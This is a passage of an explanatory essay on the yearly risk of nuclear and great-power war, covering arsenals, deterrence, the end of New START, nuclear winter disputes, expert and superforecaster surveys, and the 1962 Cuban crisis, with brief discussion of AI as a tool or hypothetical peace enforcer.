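# The long-run risk of nuclear and great-power war without a superintelligence to keep the peace

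## What is the danger, and how does AI come into it?

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. The only case so far is the American bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, at the end of a war between great powers. Great powers are states with the military strength to contend with any other, and today they include at least the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons and are modernising them, and the United States has serious disputes with both of the others. As long as this continues, there is some chance of a war between them each year, and even a small yearly chance adds up over centuries.

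AI could affect the risk of war in two ways. Systems that do limited jobs for people might make war less likely by helping states check treaties, read warning data or negotiate, but they might make it more likely if used badly. A more distant possibility is that an AI far more capable than any person or government could enforce peace on all states at once. Humanity may never build such a system, perhaps by choice. The weapons and rivalries would then remain, and people would have to manage them with whatever treaties and tools they could devise.

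### Who holds the weapons

The nine states with nuclear weapons held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearly survey. The country figures below come from the institute's own table, SIPRI (2026).

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
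|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bases with the aircraft that would carry them. The military stockpile also includes warheads kept in storage for possible use. The world total of warheads still falls each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). The military stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025. All these numbers are estimates, and they are becoming harder to make because Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal and France announced in March 2026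 that it would stop too.

### How deterrence works, and where it is fragile

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Two imaginary rivals, Northland and Southland, each have 100 missiles in silos whose positions the other knows, and each missile carries three warheads. If Northland strikes first with 50 missiles, its 150 warheads may destroy nearly all of Southland's force in its 100 silos, and Northland will still have 50 missiles to dictate terms with. Southland can make the same calculation, so in a crisis each government has a reason to fire first, even if neither wanted a war.

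If Southland moves 20 of its missiles to submarines that Northland cannot find, Northland's best attack still leaves Southland with 60 warheads that can reach Northland's cities, so Northland has little to gain by striking first. Southland now has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

A state without enough submarines can adopt a riskier policy called launch on warning, which means using radars and satellites to detect an incoming attack and firing its silo missiles before any warhead lands. This also removes the advantage of a surprise attack, but a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents, so leaders would have minutes to decide, based on sensors alone. If the sensors gave a false alarm, leaders who launched would start a nuclear war while believing they were retaliating. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads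 are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is also developing an early-warning system, which Kristensen and Korda think would strengthen its second-strike capability.

Deterrence works through the fear that any nuclear use might escalate without limit, as Scouras observes in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019). Measures that make a nuclear war less destructive might therefore also make one more likely. Scouras thinks that for many proposals, including arsenal cuts, analysts often cannot tell whether the net effect would be good or bad.

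### The situation in late 2026

For half a century, agreements between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. The last, New START, took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) and 700 deployed launchers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, leaving strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026).

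Both governments could now add warheads without building new missiles. All 400 deployed American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three, as Northland's missiles did in the example above. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists calculate that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could. They consider that highly unlikely but think selective additions are possible over the next few years. They worry at least as much about the loss of inspections and data, because planners who cannot see the other side's forces tend to assume the worst.

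The wider system of restraint is also in trouble. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers in the treaty promise to move towards disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years. The 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without consensus on a final document, as the previous two had. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair had already cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

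China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country and could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, so Perry World House's description of three nuclear "peers" is premature by that measure. But China's buildup already makes arms control harder. Two rivals can agree to equal limits, but an American government that wants to match Russia and China combined needs a bigger force than either of them, and neither has a reason to agree to that. American officials increasingly object to limits that leave China out, and China declines to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller.

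The three governments also have no regular dialogue. Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) warns that one of them could mistake another's modernisation or routine military activity for preparation to escalate.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

People use "nuclear war" for events of very different sizes, so an estimate of its probability means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to. Four sizes of war matter here.

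1. **One weapon used.** A single detonation in anger. A demonstration over empty sea might kill nobody; a bomb on a large city could kill hundreds of thousands.
2. **Ten million dead.** The largest expert survey on the subject uses this threshold for a nuclear catastrophe.
3. **A tenth of humanity dead**, which today means about 800 million people.
4. **Extinction.** Nobody survives.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

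A war can escalate from one level to the next. Scouras counts small nuclear wars as part of the global danger because they make large ones more likely. Blast, heat and fallout alone could kill more than ten million people. Whether a war would kill a tenth of humanity depends largely on the effects of smoke.

### Soot, cold and hunger

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings, vehicles and fuel across many square kilometres. If enough material burns at once and the wind is light, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries soot upward. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises further and can remain for years while winds spread it around the globe. Less sunlight then reaches the ground, so temperatures and rainfall drop and frosts shorten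 the growing season. The heated upper air also loses ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates the extra deaths from skin cancer. Scientists first described this chain of effects in the early 1980s and called it nuclear winter.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites famine estimates published by Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022, which suggest that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Xia's team reached these totals by using climate, crop and fishery models to simulate the effects of six amounts of stratospheric soot. In the smallest case, 100 weapons of roughly Hiroshima's size send up 5 million tonnes of soot. The bombs kill 27 million people, and another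 255 million have no food by the end of the second year. With 250 such weapons and 16 million tonnes of soot, the number without food rises to 926 million. In the largest case, 4,400 bigger weapons send up 150 million tonnes. The bombs kill 360 million people and 5.3 billion go without food, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

On these figures, the bombs alone would kill less than a tenth of humanity, even in the largest war. Hunger would kill a tenth if the war produced enough soot, somewhere between 5 and 16 million tonnes.

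The death tolls depend heavily on the assumptions that international food trade stops completely and that farmers do not turn to greenhouses, hardier crops or unusual foods such as seaweed. The same team also modelled a case in which people eat the crops that now feed animals, waste no food at home and share food equally across all countries. Production was then enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, a level at which the team otherwise expected 2.5 billion people to starve. Perfect sharing after a nuclear war and a total, lasting end to the grain trade are both hard to believe, so the toll for any given amount of soot probably lies between the two results. The largest case also looks extreme compared with present forces, since 4,400 weapons is more than the number of warheads deployed worldwide in January 2026.

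All of this depends on the soot rising high enough, and two research groups have disagreed for years about whether it would. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their work. Both groups used the same climate model to simulate the same war, in which each side uses 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, started with 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, in line with studies of the wartime Hamburg fire and a Canadian wildfire. In their simulation, well over half of it reached the stratosphere within weeks, and average temperatures fell to their lowest in a thousand years. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fire itself first. Their fire produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 9 kilometres,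 where rain removed 78 per cent in two months. They found a small effect on climate that faded after a few years.

Reisner's group then ran a simulation with the soot in the same part of the atmosphere as in Mills's, and found large climate effects lasting a decade or longer. The two teams' disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how the fires behave, rather than how the climate responds to the soot.

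The main disagreement is about fuel. Reisner's group at Los Alamos had modelled a suburb of Atlanta. Robock and colleagues objected that it held less than 1 gram of burnable material per square centimetre, when a firestorm needs about 4. They also objected that the simulated air was too dry, because moisture releases heat as it condenses and so lifts smoke higher. Their other objection was that the simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, while those at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's group ran new cases with more fuel. They agreed that their original fire had not become a firestorm and that the role of moisture needed more research. But they argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres anyway, because the buildings there are mostly concrete.

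In a third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a team from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, modelled individual fire plumes and fed the results into a global model. According to ZME Science, the team found that suburban fires had little or no effect on the climate, while fires in dense urban areas could produce three times the cooling that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

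Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists have generally found severe climate effects and weapons-laboratory scientists mild ones, and connects the split to institutional interests. If smoke from burning enemy cities would starve the attacker too, a first strike makes no sense even when it succeeds, and laboratories that design weapons have little reason to welcome that conclusion. But the Livermore team works at such a laboratory and found strong cooling where fuel was dense, so the assumption about fuel seems to explain more of the disagreement than where the scientists work.

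The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, follows the chain from detonation to fire, soot, climate, harvests and society. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step, and that the least understood steps are how cities burn and how people would respond. It includes no modeling of its own and does not estimate deaths for any war. For future studies, it proposes four baseline scenarios of 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 detonations, the largest less than half the size of Xia's largest case. It also recommends running the same scenarios in several models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. A United Nations panel is to publish its own study in 2027.

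After any war that burns many dense cities, a famine that kills hundreds of millions or billions of people is a serious possibility, but nobody can yet say how likely it would be.

### Why extinction looks much less likely

Even under the worst of these famine estimates, roughly a billion people survive. In Xia's simulations, Australia still grows enough wheat to feed its people after the largest war, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries.

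To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to do this directly, but they say it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats, so it could contribute to an extinction with several causes.

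Scouras is more categorical and sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". He argues partly from the history of such fears. In 1942 physicists on the American bomb project asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that this was virtually impossible. Later fears of extinction centred on worldwide fallout, then damage to the ozone layer, then nuclear winter. Fallout proved more limited than feared, and he says few scientists think nuclear winter threatens the whole species.

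He goes further than his evidence when he denies that nuclear war is an existential risk at all. His argument is about extinction, and he accepts that such a war could set civilisation back by centuries. Crop models cannot settle the separate question of whether the survivors would recover.

### Tools, treaties and an enforcer

States already use some AI in nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which they warn of nuclear use, decide on it and order it. Much of this is secret, but Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI has so far mostly done support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and doing routine monitoring. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but have made no formal commitments against them.

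These systems are tool AI, meaning AI that does bounded tasks for people and pursues no long-run goals of its own. Other examples are a program that counts missile launchers in satellite photographs and one that drafts treaty language for a negotiator. A superintelligence, by contrast, is an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A guarantor is an authority that can indefinitely detect and punish any state's breach of a peace agreement. A world government with overwhelming force would qualify, and a superintelligence might. Nothing that exists today qualifies. The United Nations Security Council comes closest on paper, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto action against themselves.

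The case for a guarantor starts from a weakness in treaties. Suppose Northland and Southland agree to keep only ten missiles each. Both would be safer, but a government that secretly kept 60 could dictate terms to the other. Even if both leaders are honest, neither can guarantee that whoever holds power in thirty years will keep the agreement. Theorists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Better inspection tools would make cheating harder to hide, but they would not stop a state from openly setting a treaty aside, as Russia did when it suspended New START.

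A guarantor could punish that state, but nobody could take back its power if it went wrong. Can tools and treaties keep the risk low for as long as nuclear weapons exist, or does a lasting peace need an enforcer that no state can defy?

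## How likely is a nuclear war in any one year?

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) explains why the number of past nuclear wars is a poor guide to the risk in any one year. Counting past cases, the usual method, gave one nuclear war in 72 years as of 2018, or about 1.4 per cent a year. But in 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had no retaliation to fear, which is no longer true of any nuclear power. The danger also changes with politics from year to year, and several later incidents might have ended in war. A large enough war might have left nobody to do the counting, so the absence of one from the record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

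Leaving out 1945 gives a count of zero, which doesn't help much more, because eighty years is too short a period to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent a year from one of 0.1 per cent. If the true risk were 1 per cent, the world would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 92 per cent.

Researchers also estimate the risk by breaking the path to war into steps and assigning each a probability, by asking specialists, or by asking people who have proved good at forecasting other events.

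### Multiplying the steps to war

Engineers have a similar problem with machines that have never failed. Until July 2000 nobody had died in a Concorde crash, so by a simple count it was the safest airliner in the world. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* divides that month's crash into four steps: a tyre burst on runway debris, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. The first two steps had happened repeatedly before. Concorde's tyres failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a tank. By combining this record with a reasonable guess at the likelihood of the last two steps, an analyst could have seen the danger before anyone died.

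Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, applied this approach in 2008 to a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Baum and colleagues set out the calculation, which multiplies four numbers:

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering events per year | 0.06 | Three events, or about one every 17 years |
| Chance that a trigger becomes a major crisis | 0.33 | One of the three did |
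| Chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |
| Chance that first use grows into full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

Multiplying the low values together gives 0.02 per cent a year, and multiplying the high values gives 0.5 per cent. The 25-fold gap comes entirely from the two steps that have never happened. Hellman's later description of the 2008 work gives 0.01, rather than 0.1, as the lowest chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, which would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002 per cent.

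Baum and colleagues think the first two numbers also needed ranges. Hellman's three triggers were the Cuban crisis itself, a threat by President Reagan to blockade Cuba again, and NATO's plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. There could have been one trigger or five if events had gone slightly differently.

Hellman has since adopted a rougher method that estimates the risk only to the nearest power of ten. He counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence, starting in 1955. A risk of 10 per cent a year looks too high, because the chance of surviving 66 years at that rate is about one in 1,000. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. If a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis happened every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in that time, and he expects at least one would end in nuclear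 war. That leaves about 1 per cent a year, by which he means anything from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

The argument against 0.1 per cent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. With one such crisis in 66 years, that implies an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which implies 0.015 per cent a year. Two out of three such crises would have to end in war for them alone to produce an annual risk of 1 per cent. Other routes to war add some risk, but Hellman's central figure is at the high end of what this record supports.

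One of those other routes is a false alarm. A 2013 model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler follows an alarm up the American chain of command. The alarm automatically triggers a first conference of officers, who may dismiss it or pass it to a second conference that assesses the threat. The second conference may pass it to a third, which briefs the president, who may then order a launch. The model multiplies the yearly rate of alarms by the chance that an alarm gets past each stage. It does this separately for calm periods and crises, because officers are more likely to believe an alarm when they already expect an attack. It also treats ordinary alarms separately from a terrorist nuclear explosion that a government mistakes for an enemy strike.

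Baum and colleagues tried to list every route, and found fourteen:

- **Six begin with a deliberate first strike.** The starting point is a direct conventional war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting. Each can escalate because a government chooses to escalate or because events escape its control.
- **Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that a state mistakes for an attack by another state.** Someone may detonate a state's weapon without authority, terrorists may build their own, or a weapon may explode by accident at home or abroad.
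- **Four begin with a false alarm.** The cause may be a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a scientific rocket, an operator's mistake or a technical fault.

Adding the yearly rates of all fourteen scenarios would give the total risk. The team collected 60 historical incidents as data but declined to calculate a total, because historians disagree about how close each incident came to war and the team thought any figure based on such guesses would probably be badly wrong. Still, the list of scenarios shows how much the earlier models leave out. Hellman's model covers one kind of crisis between two countries, so even if his inputs were right, the risk of nuclear war anywhere would be higher than his result.

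### What experts and superforecasters expect

The alternative is to ask people to judge the whole question. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) put the same questions to nuclear specialists and to successful forecasters in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. The project was a joint effort by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

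The 110 experts each had at least five years' experience relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant postgraduate degree. The other 41 participants were "superforecasters", people who had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments or had later shown equal skill. The researchers first interviewed senior specialists to find out where they disagreed, then ran two surveys, one from March to May 2024 on the risks and another that summer on policies. The typical participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. In addition, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

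The main question asked how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

The last column comes from a short calculation. If the chance of a catastrophe is *h* each year, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. That must equal 1 − *P*, where *P* is the forecast for the whole period. So:

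*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

For the median expert, *P* is 0.05 and *n* is about 21 years, which gives an annual risk of roughly 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. The median superforecaster's 1 per cent gives 0.05 per cent a year, or one in 2,000. These rates are averages, because the formula spreads the risk evenly over the period, while the actual risk would be higher during a crisis and lower in calm years.

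Participants who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low estimates pointed to the absence of nuclear war since 1945 and to leaders' strong interest in avoiding their own destruction. Some also argued that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on large cities, which they thought unlikely even if a war began.

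The experts' estimates differed more from each other than their median did from the superforecasters' median. A quarter of the experts gave at least 18.5 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year, which is as high as Hellman's estimate. Another quarter gave 1 per cent or less for the whole period, in line with the typical superforecaster.

### Which conflicts would raise the risk

Both groups considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that rivalry and those between China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Only the specialists who chose to answer on the Korean Peninsula rated their own subject clearly higher than other experts did, at 28 per cent compared with 20 per cent.

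Williams and colleagues also asked how likely certain conflicts were before 2030, and how each would change the forecast for 2045. A conflict other than an invasion of Taiwan counted if it killed more than 500 people in one calendar year.

| Event before 2030 | Chance: experts | Chance: superforecasters | Catastrophe risk multiplies by: experts | Catastrophe risk multiplies by: superforecasters |
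|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia fights the United States | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Russia fights another NATO member | 10% | 5.5% | 3 | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| China fights the United States | 10% | 6% | 1.8 | 2 |
| North Korea fights the United States | 4% | 2% | 1.7 | 2 |
| North Korea fights South Korea | 8% | 3.3% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| India fights Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 | 1 |

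An expert who started at 5 per cent would therefore rise to about 15 per cent on learning that Russia and the United States were going to fight, and to between 11 and 12 per cent on learning that China was going to invade Taiwan. Each increase would reflect both the effect of the war itself and what the news implied about how hostile the world had become.

The answers on Taiwan are hard to reconcile with the answers on rivalries. If an invasion has a 25 per cent chance and multiplies the risk by 2.3, then about 57 per cent of futures with a nuclear catastrophe also contain an invasion. Yet experts typically gave the rivalry between China and the United States only 10 to 15 per cent of the responsibility for a catastrophe. Some of those catastrophes would have other causes, and medians from different people need not be consistent. The mismatch is still a reason to trust the overall forecast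 more than the breakdown by conflict. The researchers also discarded at least one set of answers from a third of all participants, because the answers contradicted each other or the participant's written reasons.

Both groups thought the use of even a single weapon was unlikely. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of a deliberate detonation, other than a test, before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5 per cent. Such a detonation would multiply the experts' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by four, to about 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' by 6.7, to about 7 per cent, so neither group thought that one detonation would probably lead to 10 million deaths. A launch in response to a false alarm would triple both groups' estimates. An accidental explosion would leave the median forecast unchanged, and about 15 per cent of participants thought it would lower the risk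 by frightening governments into action.

### Why superforecasters give lower numbers

The estimates differ partly because superforecasters gave every conflict in the table a lower chance of starting. More of the difference seems to come from what each group expects once a war has begun. Both groups thought that a war between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk, but that raises the typical expert's estimate to 15 per cent and the typical superforecaster's to only 3 per cent. Superforecasters evidently expect even a war between the two largest nuclear powers to cause far fewer than 10 million nuclear deaths in most cases.

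Their general beliefs do not explain this. Williams and colleagues asked everyone whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring retaliation, whether nuclear energy spreads weapons and whether total disarmament is a good goal. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

Selection may explain some of it. People who fear nuclear war have more reason to make a career of preventing it, and to spend hours on a survey about it. In the survey, experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts and those with government ties lower ones, although there were too few of them to rule out chance.

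The superforecasters' record justifies giving their view a little extra weight. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that were resolved within one to six months, and nobody has shown that it carries over to a rare event two decades away. Williams and colleagues tried an indirect test by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the experts' figure for a catastrophe, so ignorance of expert opinion is unlikely to explain their lower numbers. Experts were better at predicting their colleagues' views on specific events before 2030. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the catastrophe figure gave a median forecast of 25 per cent, while the best third gave 2 per cent. But experts who did well on the specific events tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the test does not show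 which group is more accurate.

The sample has gaps that could matter more than any of this. A quarter of the experts were born in the United States and 15 per cent in Pakistan, but very few participants came from eastern Europe or East Asia, so the survey contains little first-hand knowledge of how Russia, China or the Koreas make decisions. It was in English only, and most experts worked at universities or think tanks rather than in governments or armed forces. The forecasts also predate the expiry of New START without a successor.

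### How earlier surveys compare

Williams and colleagues collected results from other surveys, in which specialists gave yearly probabilities from about 0.1 to 2 per cent, but the surveys asked about very different events.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047, not just as a warning shot | 29% | 0.68% |
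| Tetlock, 1997 | 23 non-experts | Same | 30% | 0.71% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War, with about 80 million dead | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% or 0.45% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
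| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 4% | 0.05% |

The Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) has two entries because Williams and colleagues report its result as both 5 per cent over 25 years and 6.8 per cent by 2030.

The Lugar Survey, run by Senator Richard Lugar's office, gave the highest rate, 2.2 per cent a year. It also used one of the least demanding definitions, under which a single nuclear attack would count. No such attack has happened in the 21 years since, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a risk of 2.2 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of no attack in 21 years.

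The rates generally fall as the event gets worse, but the superforecasters' rates do not. In 2022 they put the chance that a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, would die at about 0.05 per cent a year. In 2024 a partly or wholly different group gave the same yearly rate for the death of 10 million. The smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one, and is probably much more likely, because many wars could kill tens of millions without starting a global famine. People may be able to judge that a nuclear disaster is very unlikely without being able to say how much less likely a larger one is.

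The only estimates of the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe are individual judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century, or 0.001 per cent a year. The superforecasters' rate for the death of a tenth of humanity comes to about 5 per cent a century. Together, the two figures imply that roughly one such disaster in fifty would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

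In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named malicious use of AI and nuclear war followed by famine as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century, as Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. At the launch, co-chair Natalia Kanem described the extinction risk only as "non-zero". According to Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, the commission took its odds from the 2022 tournament, so its warning is not an independent estimate.

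### How far to trust the numbers

Forecasters normally improve by making many predictions and checking the results. They can't practice this way on nuclear war, and the lack of practice shows when people estimate the probability of each step to war separately.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, held three workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe the results. In all, 36 people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and proven forecasters. At each workshop they considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance of moving up each step of a ladder:

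1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary strikes an American state with nuclear weapons.

Participants' estimates of the chance that one crisis with China would escalate to an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the same crisis happened once a second, the average wait for an attack would be eleven seconds under one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under another's.

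Much of this difference comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. Both might call every step "unlikely", and neither has any experience that would show which number is better. Hellman's four-step calculation has the same weakness, although he had historical data for two of the steps.

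Workshop participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. Kwong and colleagues calculated that participants typically put 70 to 75 per cent of the chance of an all-out war on a single path of escalation. But for every crisis they chose at least five different paths between them, so most of this confidence must have been misplaced. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a war was more likely to stop at each nuclear step than to reach the next. Expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was. Kwong and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from poor understanding of escalation rather than from the forecasting method.

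The method probably widened the spread, though. Some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and estimating the chance of skipping steps was optional, which may have biased participants towards step-by-step escalation. In the 2024 survey, which asked one direct question, the middle half of expert answers spanned less than a factor of twenty, which is still wide but usable. The workshop estimates also describe what happens after a crisis has begun, so converting them into a yearly risk would require the rate of crises, which is itself uncertain.

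### Why use them at all

Governments already act on such estimates. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that the United States was reluctant to give Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it feared nuclear use. He added that even a rise in the risk from 5 to 15 per cent would be extremely serious.

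When people describe the risk in words instead of numbers, they still disagree, but the disagreement is harder to see. Williams and colleagues recall that in 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers thought "a real possibility" meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

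A rough estimate can also be enough for a decision. Hellman compares nuclear war with the impact of an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, which has about one chance in 100 million each year. The world could rely on deterrence indefinitely if its annual risk of failure were that low, but not if it were 1 per cent. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is still accurate enough to distinguish these two cases.

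A reasonable central range for the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is 0.05 to 0.25 per cent a year, which runs between the medians of the two groups that studied the question most closely in 2024. The evidence does not rule out 1 per cent, which Hellman and a quarter of the experts support, or a figure several times below 0.05. Kwong and colleagues advise giving such estimates to no more than one significant figure and stating the uncertainty alongside. If the war killed exactly 10 million people, the central range would imply an average of 5,000 to 25,000 deaths a year, but a famine could make the toll a hundred times larger.

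## What do the near misses show?

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so much of what people believe about the risk comes from near misses, which are incidents or crises that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Some were false alarms, in which a sensor or computer wrongly indicated an attack. These usually lasted minutes, and the outcome depended on how officers interpreted the warnings. Others were crises, in which two governments were in conflict for days or months and either might have chosen to escalate.

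*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 near misses from 1962 to 2002. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more, because nuclear states keep such incidents secret.

### Cuba, October 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first he and most of his advisers wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. His staff drafted a television speech announcing that the air strikes had taken place. But Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold the story for a week, and in that time he and several advisers came to prefer a naval blockade. They did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Hellman points out that this became public only in 1992. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert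 McNamara, later said that an invading force would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons.

The worst day was 27 October. The Soviet navy had sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted them and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but Moscow had not told the submarine commanders. Aboard the submarine B-59 the temperature was about 50 degrees, sailors were fainting, and the crew's only news came from snatches of American radio. That night the submarine's batteries ran down and it had to surface among its pursuers.

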